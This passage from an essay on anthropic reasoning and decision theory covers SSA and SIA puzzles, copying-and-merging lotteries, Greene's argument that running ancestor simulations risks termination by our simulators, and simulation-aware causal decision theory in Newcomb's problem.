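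He thinks that whether CDT favors the plan depends on what causation is. If a long run of coincidences would not amount to causation, the government should reject the plan under CDT. If it would, a government that expects to adopt the plan should think it has a strange causal power, and one that expects not to should think it has no such power. Under CDT, the government should then do whatever it expects to do.

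In an appendix, Bostrom describes the reverse situation, in which each expectation undermines itself. In his Meta-Newcomb problem, the predictor may already have set the contents of the opaque box or may wait to see what you choose. A second predictor, who is rarely wrong, tells you that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor will wait, or you will take one and the first predictor has already acted. If you expect to take both, your choice controls the contents, so you should take one. If you expect to take one, the contents are fixed, so you should take both. A naive evidential reasoner just takes the opaque box and gets the million.

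### Objective chances and the digits of pi

Quantum Joe is an amateur scientist who has discovered that he is alone in the universe so far. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a one in ten chance, and connects it to a machine that will make 10,000 clones of him unless the digit is 0. If it is 0, nobody else will ever exist. According to the formula, Joe should be about 99.9% confident that the digit will be 0.

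This appears to violate Lewis's Principal Principle, which roughly requires you to match your credence in an outcome to its known objective chance. The principle has an exception for "inadmissible" information, and Bostrom argues that Joe's knowledge of his place among all observers is inadmissible. On Lewis's view, chances summarize patterns of facts about the world, and those facts don't include who anybody is. Joe can therefore accept that the chance of a 0 is 10% and still expect a 0.

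That makes SSA and the Principal Principle consistent. But the usual example of inadmissible information is a reliable report from the future, and knowing you came first doesn't seem anything like having such a report. Bostrom himself calls Joe's second-guessing of quantum physics deeply counterintuitive.

The same reasoning supports the Doomsday argument, which concerns real people. Roughly 60 billion humans have lived before you. Suppose you begin with a 5% credence that there will be 200 billion humans in total and a 95% credence that there will be 200 trillion. Your place in the birth order is a thousand times as likely if the total is 200 billion, so by SSA your credence in that total should rise from 5% to about 98%. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, develops a different version of the Principal Principle and uses it to defuse the argument.

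The philosopher John Leslie, who defends the Doomsday argument, did not think that Eve could use similar reasoning to dismiss the risk of pregnancy. He held that the reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is already as good as determined, and that ours is not. Bostrom disagreed, and added that even if Leslie were right, we could still judge SSA by what it would imply in a world we knew to be deterministic.

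A variant in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) avoids the issue of determinism. Adam and Eve know pi to two decimal places and can now calculate it to five. Before doing so, they resolve to have a child unless the fifth decimal place is 7. If they initially give each digit a one in ten chance, and having a child would lead to two billion descendants, SSA gives odds of more than a hundred million to one that the digit is 7. It is necessarily 9. Their mistake is understandable because they haven't done the calculation, but it is strange that a plan to have children should make them so confident about a digit of pi.

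### Copies in sealed rooms

SIA favours worlds that contain many people with your evidence, so an agent who wants to exploit it has to create people who cannot tell themselves apart from her, and create them if the *good* event happens. Suppose the boulder is rolling towards the puppy, and you set up a machine that will make a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if and only if the boulder swerves. You then walk into a sealed white room yourself. The copies remember walking in, and nobody inside can see the boulder.

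To apply SIA here, you have to count people at particular moments rather than whole lives, because your evidence changes when you enter the room.

| When | People with your evidence if the boulder swerves | People with your evidence if it doesn't | Credence in a swerve under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before you enter | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Inside the room | 1,000,000,000,001 | 1 | 0.999999999 |
| Afterwards, if the machine merges everyone into one person | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
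| Afterwards, if everyone simply walks out | 1,000,000,000,001 | 1 | 0.999999999 until you look |

Before you enter, you should expect nothing unusual, because the machine will produce the extra people only later, and their evidence will differ from yours in that they will be in a white room. Once inside, you should be almost certain that the boulder swerved, because you could be any of a trillion copies if it did and only one person if it didn't. If the machine then merges everyone, or kills all but one, the remaining person should expect to find the puppy dead.

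Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads changes in the same way under SIA. It falls from 50% to 33% when she wakes, then returns to 50% on Wednesday, when the experiment is over and one person remains whichever way the coin landed.

So with SIA, EDT gives you no reason to build the machine for the puppy's sake, because when you decide, your credence in a swerve is 0.001 whether you build it or not. But you can foresee that you will soon become confident of something you now think very unlikely, and that if everyone walks out, you will probably be unpleasantly surprised.

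You might want to leave a note in the room telling yourself not to believe it. Whether you should depends on whose beliefs you want to be accurate. In a thousand separate trials, the boulder would swerve about once. Without the note, the solitary originals in the other 999 trials would be wrong, and the trillion and one people in the trial where it swerved would be right. If everyone had the note and trusted it, the reverse would be true.

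### Winning the lottery by copying yourself

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the same mechanism to a lottery. You are a computer program and buy a ticket with one chance in a billion of winning. You suspend yourself before the draw. If you win, your computer wakes a trillion copies of you for ten seconds, long enough to see that they have won, then merges them into one program that carries on. If you lose, you just wake up. The lottery uses a quantum process, so if quantum events split the world into branches, your ticket wins in one of them.

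The trillion copies outweigh the billion-to-one odds by a thousand to one. If experiences count in proportion to the number of copies having them, you should be about 99.9% confident of seeing a win when you wake. The winning copies then merge without feeling anything happen. It seems you can expect to wake up rich and stay rich.

Yudkowsky considers several responses and is uncomfortable with all of them. One is to accept that the trick works. Another, suggested to him by Bostrom, is that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This appears to break the rules of probability, because if you are 99.9% likely to be a winner after five seconds, and winners stay winners, you should be 99.9% likely to be a winner after fifteen.

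SIA, applied to people at a given time, gives Bostrom's answer. Your credence in a win is one in a billion before the draw, 99.9% during the ten seconds, and one in a billion again after the merger. The apparent contradiction comes from assuming that each person awake after five seconds has a whole successor after fifteen. A commenter under *The Anthropic Trilemma* argued that merging a trillion people destroys all but one of them, or equivalently that each contributes a trillionth of the survivor. If you multiply the winners' 99.9% by a trillionth and leave the loser's 0.1% unchanged, the chance of being a surviving winner returns to about one in a billion.

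Many people will find it hard to see the merger as a massacre, since the copies are identical and nobody notices it. Another commenter replied that nobody notices being dead either. A third proposed skipping the merger and using the prize money to run the copies in lockstep forever. Under SIA, nearly everyone who wakes will then be a winner and will stay one. But your chance of winning before the draw is still one in a billion, so you have no new reason to buy a ticket.

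You would have such a reason if you regarded every future copy as equally yourself and added up their good fortune. But then the copies would be worth having because you cause them to exist. An agent who averages over the copies has little reason to want them. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* concludes that such an agent would not give up a chocolate bar now so that one copy would get two bars after a win, since the return is two bars divided by a million trillion.

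The calculation still leaves open what you should expect to *see next*, the question that troubled Yudkowsky. One of his options is to deny that there is any fact about which future person you will be. He was reluctant to deny this because even a completely selfish person could not jump off a cliff believing that somebody else would hit the ground. He also pointed out that quantum branching avoids the problem, because splitting and merging branches leaves their total weight unchanged, but he saw no comparable rule for copying programs.

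One commenter, who had worked on the question since 1997, eventually decided that anticipation should play no part in a decision theory for agents who can copy and merge themselves, but admitted that this leaves hard cases. For example, someone who expects to be tortured in an hour might want to know whether to make as many untortured copies of herself as possible before then, and it is not obvious how to restate that wish without mentioning what she expects to experience.

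### Which result is harder to accept

SIA thus has its own version of mind over matter, but there is a good case that it is less bad than SSA's. An SSA reasoner facing the boulder expects the trick to work after only making a promise. If she also follows EDT, she would pay for access to the button and look for opportunities to use it. An SIA reasoner would not pay for the sealed rooms for the puppy's sake. She ends up with a false belief only if she enters one of the rooms, and even then, over many trials, most of the people who hold that belief are right.

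Bostrom defends SSA by arguing that any rule of probabilistic reasoning will mislead some of the people who use it. He imagines a dungeon with 100 prisoners, 90 of them in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in red ones. By SSA, each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, and if they all bet accordingly, 90 win. It would be unfair to blame the rule for the ten who lose. Adam, as one of the first two humans, is in an unusual position like theirs.

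The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ten unlucky prisoners have the same evidence as the 90 lucky ones, whereas only Eve shares Adam's evidence, and she is misled too. If we imagine many separate worlds, each with its own Adam and Eve, almost every couple who make the resolution wait in vain.

A better reply for a defender of SSA is that the calculation applies only if those worlds are not all real. Suppose that ten solitary agents in distant parts of one universe each face a boulder, make the resolution, and know about the others. All their later people would be missing only if all ten boulders swerved, and the chance of that is 10⁻³⁰, which is too small for even the promise of trillions of people to make it likely. Each agent should therefore be almost sure that the universe will contain many later people whatever happens to her own boulder, and her credence in a swerve returns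 to about 0.1%. SSA gives its strange answer only when few such trials ever take place, so no one could compile a long record of failures that an SSA reasoner who knew about the trials would not have predicted. A drawback is that her confidence about her own boulder depends on whether nine strangers elsewhere are making the same resolution.

Bostrom's other defence comes from cosmology. If the universe is big enough, somebody somewhere makes each possible observation, including mistaken ones, so the mere fact that an observation occurs cannot count against any theory of such a universe. Bostrom argues that to test these theories we have to ask how likely a *random* observer is to see what we see, which SSA lets us do. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, agrees that such "freak observers" may seem to require SSA. He proposes instead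 to condition on everything you know apart from who and when you are, and argues that this gives the right results without SSA or SIA.

SIA has a drawback too, because it favours larger universes before anyone has gathered evidence. Bostrom illustrates this with a "presumptuous philosopher", who tells physicists they needn't run an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe's size. *Is Many Likelier than Few* finds several arguments for SIA flawed or at best inconclusive.

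But SSA reasoners can be just as presumptuous. Suppose that both theories put the Earth at the centre of a sphere of inhabited space, that one theory makes the sphere much larger, and that everyone elsewhere can tell they are not at the centre. An SIA reasoner then waits for the experiment, because she knows she isn't one of the extra people. An SSA reasoner who counts everyone in her reference class bets heavily on the smaller sphere. Both rules can lead a philosopher to disagree with the physicists, but only SSA gives Adam a reason to expect a deer because of what he has promised to do if none comes.

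## Whether a civilization should run simulations of its own past

Unlike the one or two people in the cases so far, a civilization able to run ancestor simulations would have to decide collectively whether to do so. If Bostrom's simulation argument is right, a decision to run them looks like evidence that we live in one. Whether that would be good news depends on how simulators treat the people they create. One proposal is to give simulated people a pleasant afterlife, so that we may expect one ourselves. The opposing argument is that we should not run any simulations, because simulators may switch off any world that starts running its own.

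### Simulations with an afterlife

A contributor to LessWrong proposed that people work towards simulating worlds very like ours, but with an afterlife. When someone in such a simulation dies, the computer moves her intact into a second stage that is long and pleasant but finite, where she rejoins everyone from her world who died before her. The simulated people would be new individuals rather than replicas of anyone who has lived, but their first lives would be like ours, and there would be a great many of them. We would then have to take seriously the possibility that we are in the first stage of such a simulation and that our own dead have gone on to the second.

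The proposer gave purely illustrative figures for how confident a well-informed person should be that she lives in a simulation. She might start at 1% after reading the simulation argument and rise to 4% once many people were raising money for the plan. Her confidence would reach 20% when the simulations were ready but not switched on, 50% when they were running, and 95% if nearly all of them produced simulations of their own. People might donate to the project after a bereavement, partly as a symbol and partly in hope.

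One reader objected that our world either is a simulation or isn't, and nothing we do can change that. This is the dominance argument again, and a causal decision theorist will accept it. The proposer expected this and was relying on people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. Their enthusiasm would also give everyone else evidence. If a determined minority in our world wants to build simulated heavens, a similar minority may well have existed one level up and may have built one for us. A causal decision theorist could therefore become more hopeful about an afterlife as she watched other people work for one, while still having no selfish reason to help them.

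Another reader objected that a negligible probability multiplied by ten is still negligible. The proposer replied with a wager, arguing that an afterlife might amount to trillions of lifetimes, so even somebody with only slight doubts about CDT might think it worth a contribution. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests a strategy against catastrophes that also combines the simulation argument with an "evidentialist wager", on which a person who gives EDT only a little credence should follow it when the stakes are far higher according to EDT. An equally small chance of an equally large loss cancels a wager of this size, and it isn't hard to think of such a loss.

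Simulations that include an afterlife also raise the question of why we aren't in heaven already. If a simulated person spends 70 years alive and then 70,000 in heaven, only one in 1,001 of her moments comes before death. Someone who applies SSA to moments of experience, and includes moments in heaven in her reference class, should be surprised to find herself not yet dead if such simulations are common. Her odds that they exist should fall by a factor of about 1,000. Under SIA the odds don't fall, because SIA counts only the moments that share her evidence, and the time in heaven adds none of those. The objection is related to the Doomsday argument, and anyone who can resist that argument can probably resist this one too.

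### The risk of termination

The computer outside all the simulations must perform every calculation that a simulated computer performs. John Tierney concluded from this in The New York Times in 2007 that, if we live in a simulation, starting one of our own might end our world by overloading the computer that runs it.

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene argues that our simulators might terminate our simulation if we ran ancestor simulations of our own. Suppose that a ground-level computer runs billions of ancestor simulations, and that the people in each of them build a computer that does the same. The program would never finish. Greene calls this the "hanging problem" and notes that people today usually terminate a program that loops forever or exhausts its machine. We couldn't escape the danger by programming our simulations to stop before their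 inhabitants started simulating, because that would be evidence that our simulators had taken the same precaution with us.

Simulators could alter a troublesome simulation instead of ending it. They might change its physics so that its computers fail, or its people so that they lose interest in building them. But this would ruin a simulation meant for research. Historians who wanted to know what caused the First World War would run the period many times with different starting conditions, and would learn little from a version with different physics or human psychology. Entertainment needs far fewer runs, so Greene assumes that if we live in a simulation, it is at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment.

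Greene models the decision with a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past, with varied starting conditions and chance events. Nobody inside a simulation can tell that they are simulated. The program terminates any simulated Margaret who chooses to run it and lets the others live out a natural lifespan.

| | Runs the program | Doesn't run it |
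|---|---|---|
| Margaret at ground level | 1 | 0 |
| Margaret in a simulation | −1 | 0 |

Let p₁ again be her probability of being simulated if she runs the program. Then

V(run) = (1 − p₁) × 1 + p₁ × (−1) = 1 − 2p₁

V(don't run) = 0

EDT recommends against running the program whenever p₁ is above one half. With a million simulated Margarets who all choose as she does, p₁ is about 0.999999 and running it is worth almost −1.

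Greene justifies the high value of p₁ by expecting the Margarets' choices to correlate, since they all have much the same reasons for and against running the program. The argument needs very little correlation. Suppose that if the ground-level Margaret runs the program, each of the million simulated ones has a chance m of running it too. Then p₁ is 1,000,000m/(1 + 1,000,000m), which exceeds one half when m is more than one in a million. SSA and SIA agree on this figure. They can still disagree about Margaret's probability of being simulated if she *refuses*, but that no longer matters, because she then gets 0 whether or not she is simulated.

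In the button game, being a copy was bad news whichever button the player pressed. Here the only harm comes to a simulated Margaret who runs the program, and running it causes that harm. CDT can therefore also recommend refusing, if Margaret already thinks she is more likely than not to be simulated. But that credence depends on what she expects to do, so she faces the same circularity as the causal decision theorist in the version of the button game where copies did better by pressing "not sim". Greene reports that on some versions of CDT her deliberation never settles and the theory recommends neither option. An evidential decision theorist avoids the circularity by supposing each act in turn, and the argument relies on EDT only for this.

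Refusing would also be good news for Margaret. If she expects to refuse, for reasons that would persuade her equally at ground level, she can infer that she is probably there. Greene suggests the same may be true of us. A civilization that saw the danger would not run ancestor simulations, which would make Bostrom's second claim true and give us a reason to think our world isn't a simulation.

Of course, we don't know that our simulators would terminate us. Suppose the results of running simulations are worth 1, termination would cost us D instead, and t is the probability that simulators terminate a civilization that tries. EDT then recommends going ahead only if

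p₁ × t < 1/(D + 1)

For Margaret, t and D are both 1, which gives the threshold of one half. If losing the world would be a million times as bad as the results would be good, the product must be below about one in a million. Greene thinks scientists already accept such a standard. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a safety review concluded that its collisions posed no threat. If it had found even a 0.001% chance of a giant implosion, the rewards would have had to be extreme for the work to continue.

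Greene denies that the argument would forbid progress in general. All technology uses computing power, as do population growth and the exploration of other planets, but Greene holds that those demands are bounded and predictable, whereas simulations within simulations multiply without limit unless something stops them. Our survival so far is little reassurance because, as Saad points out, the apparent absence of other civilizations suggests that few have ever been in a position to trigger a shutdown.

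Greene also considers whether the simulators might move us to paradise when they end our world, but compares the idea to speculative theology because we can't predict the morals of beings so far beyond us. The LessWrong proposal has an answer, which is that if we gave our simulated people an afterlife, that would be some evidence that our simulators had done the same. Greene makes the same inference about programs that stop simulations from nesting. It would be inconsistent to accept the inference when it predicts termination and dismiss it when it predicts paradise, though the shortage of computing power gives simulators a reason to terminate us whatever their morals.

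### Detecting a simulation and running one

Greene separately argues against experiments to test whether we live in a simulation, comparing them to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. Physicists have proposed looking for traces of a simulation in the spectrum of high-energy cosmic rays. Finding none would prove little, but a positive result could change history so much that the simulation would no longer be useful for research.

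Two philosophers have replied to the argument about experiments and conclude that physicists should go ahead. They argue that discovering we live in a simulation would change very little. People would still face wars and climate change, young people would choose much the same careers, and most theists already think that an agent made the world. They add that even if the discovery did change history, people who aren't simulated could wrongly conclude that they are, through faulty science, and simulators would want to know what would follow. Both replies may be right about experiments, but neither helps a civilization that wants to run simulations, since these would burden the simulators' computer whatever anybody believed.

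Another of their replies does apply to running simulations. Simulators might be especially curious about societies that build simulations, partly because they may suspect that they are simulated themselves. If there are three levels, including ground level, and we are equally likely to be on either of the two simulated ones, the chance that our simulators are simulated is 50%. The chance is higher if we count worlds instead of levels. If every civilization on the first two levels runs 100 simulations, then 10,000 of the 10,100 simulated worlds have simulators who are themselves simulated. This is a good answer to the claim that nesting would make a simulation useless for research. It doesn't answer the hanging problem, and the two philosophers grant that computing power limits the number of levels and that we have very little idea where the limit lies.

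Finally, they observe that caution can be a reason for opposite actions. Perhaps the simulators will terminate worlds that seem unlikely ever to discover the truth, which would make it dangerous not to experiment. Simulators might likewise terminate civilizations that don't run simulations, but they are more likely to terminate those that do, because running billions of simulations would use far more of the simulators' resources.

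### Two ways in which the choice could be evidence

A civilization's choice might be evidence about its situation because its members could be among the people they simulate. The button worked the same way, and both cases require the simulated people to face the same choice. Margaret's simulations meet this requirement, since each covers her life up to the decision. But members of a 25th-century civilization that simulated only the 21st century could rule out being any of the people they were about to create, because they would know which century they appeared to live in.

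We, on the other hand, do seem to live in the 21st century, so we could be among the simulated people. This suits the afterlife proposal, in which people now would work towards simulations that their descendants would run. But those simulations would contain new individuals with their own names and histories, so Elga's indifference principle doesn't cover them. To treat yourself as an arbitrary member of such a varied group, you would need something like Bostrom's broader principle.

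Some participants wanted to recreate the actual dead by rerunning our history as closely as possible, using DNA, letters and the memories of relatives. One of them said that a single unsimulated version of us would then build the heaven for all the others. If this could be done, it would bring the case much closer to the button. A sceptic replied that the information needed to simulate a great-great-grandparent is as scattered as the atoms of Julius Caesar's last breath.

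The choice could also be evidence of what simulators one level up chose. In that case, the people we simulate need not resemble us at all, as long as we resemble the people who might have simulated us. A commenter explained this by comparing two hypotheses: that societies like ours generally go on to simulate their ancestors, and that they generally don't. Our choice is evidence for one or the other, and we are more likely to be simulated if the first is true.

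The commenter thought the evidence would be very weak, and there is good reason to agree. Our decision is only one data point, and other civilizations may think quite differently from us. In another discussion, a participant pointed out that if only one in a billion advanced civilizations ran simulations, but each ran more than a billion of them, simulated worlds would still outnumber unsimulated ones. We could infer almost nothing about those rare civilizations from our own refusal to run simulations.

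The tickle defence is also more effective here than in the button case. By the time a civilization votes on ancestor simulations, its citizens will have heard years of argument and will know roughly how people like them feel about the idea, so they will learn only a little more from the result. Nobody thinks our simulators' choices are as closely correlated with ours as an exact copy's are with the original's.

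### Does running simulations show that you are in one?

All this assumes that if we ran ancestor simulations, we should become more confident that we live in one. Bostrom claimed this in 2003. In 2006 he went further, in a passage that Greene quotes, and said that merely being about to switch the simulations on should make us more confident. Greene agrees, and holds that you are most likely to be in an ancestor simulation when you are in a position to create one.

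Two philosophers sympathetic to the simulation argument doubt the premise that discovering simulations in our own world would make it more likely that we are simulated. Peter Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, holds that the simulation argument succeeds and the Doomsday argument fails. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not.

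Thomas asks how the discovery should change our odds. By Bayes' theorem, it multiplies the odds that we are simulated by the Bayes factor

P(our world runs simulations | we are simulated) / P(our world runs simulations | we are not simulated)

where both probabilities also take into account everything we knew before. The discovery raises the odds only if this factor is above 1, that is, only if simulated worlds are more likely than ground-level ones to run simulations. Thomas credits Peter Lewis with the reason for expecting the opposite, which is that most simulations probably don't contain many simulations themselves.

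Suppose that people at ground level create 100 simulated worlds, each of which contains 100 more, and the process stops there. As Thomas notes, 99% of worlds then run no simulations. If the worlds are equally populous and you divide your credence equally among their people, the odds that you are simulated are 10,100 to 1.

| What you know about your world | Simulated worlds that fit | Ground-level worlds that fit | Odds of being simulated |
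|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 10,100 | 1 | 10,100:1 |
| It runs simulations | 100 | 1 | 100:1 |
| It runs none | 10,000 | 0 | Certain |

The ground-level world is certain to run simulations, but only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds do, so the Bayes factor for being simulated is 1/101. Learning that your world runs simulations should therefore make you slightly less confident that you are simulated, lowering the probability from 99.99% to 99%. Adding a third layer would not change the direction of this update, because the lowest layer always contains most of the worlds and runs no simulations. The odds that you are simulated would be about a million to one before you learned this and 10,100 to one after, again a fall by a factor of about 100. With only one layer, no simulated world runs simulations, so finding that yours did would prove that you were at ground level.

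Greene's premises seem to lead to that last case. If simulators always terminate a civilization that starts simulating, there is exactly one layer of simulations, and anyone who sees her simulations running can conclude that she isn't simulated. But Margaret has to choose before she can see whether hers run. A simulated Margaret who chooses to run the program makes the same choice as a ground-level Margaret, and is terminated before she can learn that she is simulated. When Margaret decides, her evidence is that she *tries* to run simulations, so what matters is how often simulated people try.

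We can adapt an example that Thomas uses for another purpose to show how much depends on this. Suppose that if we are at ground level, there is a 90% chance that nobody will ever simulate people like us and a 10% chance that there will be 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 10, and Thomas proves that the odds of our being simulated are then at least 10 to 1. Now suppose that the 10% is the chance that a ground-level civilization chooses to run simulations, and that the simulators stop any nested simulation before it starts.

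| Share of simulated civilizations that try to run simulations | Odds that we are simulated if we try | Odds that we are simulated if we refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | Certainly not simulated | 11:1 |
| One in ten | 10:1 | 10:1 |
| Half | 50:1 | 5.6:1 |
| All | 100:1 | Certainly not simulated |

Trying to run simulations of our past is evidence that we are simulated only if simulated civilizations try more often than those at ground level, one in ten of which try. They might try more often, because simulators, who chose to run simulations, would tend to create people like themselves. Or they might try less often, because a simulation of the past can end long before anybody in it has the technology. We can't infer from the simulation argument which of these effects is larger.

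The afterlife proposal depends heavily on how many simulated civilizations try to run simulations of their own. Suppose simulators always provide an afterlife worth 100, and working towards our own simulations reduces value by 10. If half of simulated civilizations try, trying raises our probability of being simulated from about 85% to 98%, and EDT values the effort at about 13.3 − 10 = 3.3. If only one in ten try, trying doesn't change that probability, so the effort is worth −10. Even if half try, a 1% chance that the simulators would terminate us for trying, at a loss of 1,000, would lower the value by 9.8 to about −6.5, and EDT would recommend against trying. An agent with impartial values could still want the simulations for the sake of the people in them.

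Greene's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it requires only that a civilization that tries to run such simulations has a substantial chance of being simulated, not that trying raises that chance. If one simulated civilization in a thousand tried, the chance would still be about 9%. That is far above the tolerable level, which would be only one in a million if termination were certain and a million times as bad as the results were good. The objection defeats the argument only if simulated civilizations almost never get as far as trying.

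Thomas also doubts that discovering simulations would be strong evidence of being in one. Someone who finds a secret laboratory full of computers knows only that they *appear* to be running simulated worlds. This would be strong evidence that she is simulated only if the appearance were much more likely in a simulation than in an unsimulated world, and Thomas sees no reason why it would be. Nor would the existence of many simulations in her own world make it likely that she lives in one of *them*, since she is looking at them from outside.

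Thomas grants that matters may be different when the simulated people are exact duplicates of the observer. She is then in the position of Dr. Evil and can no longer rule out being one of the people in the laboratory, since each of them seems to be looking at a laboratory too. The button game has only one layer of simulation, because the copies' buttons create nobody, so an agent who could verify that her button had produced copies would know that she was the original. But pressing "sim" is evidence that she is a copy, because all the copies press "sim", whereas the original might have pressed "not sim". The Bayes factor in favor of being a copy is therefore above 1 for *pressing* "sim", even though it is zero for *producing copies*.

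So duplicates correspond to the last row of the table, where every simulated civilization tries if its simulators did. A real civilization would be in that row only if it simulated its own decision in enough detail to include the people making it.

### The suffering in the simulations

A faithful simulation of the past would include its famines and wars, and if the simulated people are conscious, they would suffer as the original people did. One LessWrong commenter suggested that advanced civilizations might refuse to run ancestor simulations for this reason. Greene calls it an extraordinarily difficult question whether anyone could permissibly create a world like ours. The question involves the problem of evil and the non-identity problem, which concerns whether an act can wrong people who would never have existed without it.

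Saad describes scenarios in which simulations would be moral catastrophes, whether people ran them for research, for entertainment or as threats. The people running them need not intend any harm. Saad estimates that if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, there is a roughly 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that anyone inside is conscious.

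The LessWrong proposer replies that the afterlife makes up for the first life. The simulated people could expect a much better existence than children born on Earth, so creating them would be a kindness. That reason appeals as much to people who take two boxes in Newcomb's problem as to those who take one. The proposer also imagined laws guaranteeing every simulated person an afterlife of a minimum length and quality, and forbidding anyone to simulate human history for information without providing one, but still wasn't sure that anyone should run the simulations.

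The comparison with children is somewhat persuasive, because few people think it wrong to have a child merely because her life will include some suffering. But simulators, unlike parents, could give the people they create the good parts of life without the bad. Another commenter asked why anyone with such powers would put new minds through the early 21st century when those minds could start in the better world. An agent who wants the simulated people to have good lives has no obvious answer to that question.

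An agent who wants evidence of her own afterlife would have to simulate people whose first lives were as hard as hers and left them just as unsure of what comes next. People who began in paradise would know that their situation was different from hers, so creating them would give her no reason to think she was one of them. However generous their afterlife, the simulated people would go through those first lives so that she could expect an afterlife herself.

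## When causal decision theory also takes simulated copies into account

Causal decision theory gives an agent no reason to create simulated people just so that she can expect to have their afterlife. But what she should do under the theory can change if she might already be simulated, because a simulated agent's choice can have effects that the original's cannot. Newcomb's problem shows this once we specify how the predictor works.

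### A predictor that runs a simulation

Suppose the predictor scans the agent and runs one simulation of her facing the two boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the opaque box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. Otherwise it leaves that box empty. The original then enters the room and chooses. The two have the same experience until they choose, so by the indifference principle each should have credence 1/2 that she is the simulation. Suppose also that both want the original to have as much money as possible.

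| Who the agent is | What taking one box instead of both does to the original's money |
|---|---|
| The simulation | Adds $1,000,000 |
| The original | Subtracts $1,000 |

The simulated agent chooses before the predictor fills the real box, so her choice causes it to be full or empty. The original chooses afterwards and can only gain or give up the $1,000. Neither figure depends on what the other agent does, so by CDT's own standard, taking one box is better by

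½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The dominance argument for taking both boxes assumes that the agent can no longer affect what is in the opaque box. That is true of the original but not of the simulation, and the agent doesn't know which she is. EDT also recommends taking one box, but it puts the advantage at $999,000 because it treats her choice as evidence of what both agents do.

CDT recommends taking one box whenever her credence that she is the simulation exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. So she doesn't need to be sure how the predictor works or that simulations have experiences. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor ran a conscious simulation of her, her credence under SSA that she is that simulation is 0.5%. Taking one box is still better in expectation, by $5,000 − $995 = $4,005.

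Neal made this argument in 2006 and used it to answer the appeal to a well-informed friend. If you are the simulation, your friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take only the opaque box.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the right choice depends on the predictor's method. According to Neal, predictors could already use statistical patterns to be right often enough for EDT to recommend one box, but someone facing such a predictor should take both boxes, as CDT recommends. Neal thinks nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate people's thoughts. If functionalism is true, and a mind is anything that works in the right way, the simulation would be a conscious being who couldn't tell that she was simulated, and CDT would recommend one box.

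CDT can therefore recommend different choices for two predictors with the same record, whereas EDT's recommendation depends only on the record. Neal thinks CDT is right in every case. Predicting a human being almost perfectly plausibly requires simulating their thoughts, but not everything has to be simulated to be predicted that well, as the two sorting algorithms with identical outputs showed.

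Neal also shows that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several of them, an agent may do best to choose at random. Suppose the predictor runs 1,000 simulations, each of which gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and predicts whatever the majority choose. An agent who takes one box 60% of the time, with each simulation randomizing separately, is almost certain to find the million, because about 580 simulations will seem to take one box. She also collects the extra $1,000 in 40% of cases, so she averages about $1,000,400, compared with $1,000,000 for an agent who always takes one box.

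### What the simulated agent wants

The $499,500 advantage of taking one box depends on the simulated agent wanting the original to be rich. Suppose instead that she cares only about herself. If she is the simulation, she gains nothing by filling a box in a world she will never enter, and the predictor may switch her off as soon as she has chosen. If she is the original, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. CDT therefore recommends taking both, with an expected advantage of $500 (half of $1,000). Letting the simulation spend simulated money wouldn't change the recommendation, because the contents of her simulated box are fixed before she chooses.

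A self-regarding evidential decision theorist still takes one box. If the simulation gets nothing, she expects $500,000 (half of a million) from one box and $500 from two. The two theories then disagree as much as they do in the standard problem. A self-regarding causal decision theorist and her simulation will both take two boxes, leaving the original with $1,000.

In the LessWrong post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a mathematics student who had thought of the argument independently assumes that an agent who knew she was a simulation would try to do the best for her real counterpart. The student concedes that the theory may fail at this point, but argues that anyone designing an agent would want it to behave this way. That gives the designer a good reason to build in this concern, but it doesn't give a simulated agent who lacks the concern any reason to acquire it.

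Some agents would have the concern anyway. Someone who wants the money for a charity has no use for it in a simulation, so she should want the original to get it. An agent might also have the concern if she takes a broad view of personal identity. The simulation stops in the same mental state that the original is in just before opening the box, so the simulated agent could regard the original as her continuation. But if she survives only as the particular computation now running, the original is a different person.

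The student also argues that a reliable predictor must almost certainly be a reliable simulator. If there were some process inside the agent that it couldn't predict, she could defeat the predictor by basing her choice on that process. Even when people try to choose "at random", their choices depend on so much of the brain's state that a predictor would have to simulate most of it.

The post applies the same reasoning to "counterfactual mugging", in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it falls tails. If it falls heads, the predictor gives you $1,000,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. If you know that the coin fell tails, paying seems to lose you $100 for nothing. But if the predictor makes its prediction by simulating you being asked, you might be that simulation, and the real coin might have fallen heads. If you give the two possibilities equal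 credence and care about the original's money, paying has an expected value under CDT of half of $1,000,000 less half of $100, or $499,950.

Critics in the comments objected that a theory on which your choice affects an earlier prediction isn't CDT. One said that simulating a decision is just a way of having backward causation. The student replied by setting out the events in order: the predictor scans the agent, the simulation chooses, the predictor fills the box accordingly, and the original chooses. Every cause precedes its effect, the original never affects the prediction, and neither agent affects the other's choice.

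Another commenter compared the agent to someone who knows she descends from a famous person, but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. This kind of ignorance is ordinary and is no problem for CDT. The student's side has the stronger argument, because CDT tells an agent to weigh the possible effects of her act by their probability, and if she might be acting before the predictor does, filling the box is one of those effects.

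### Matching the best policy

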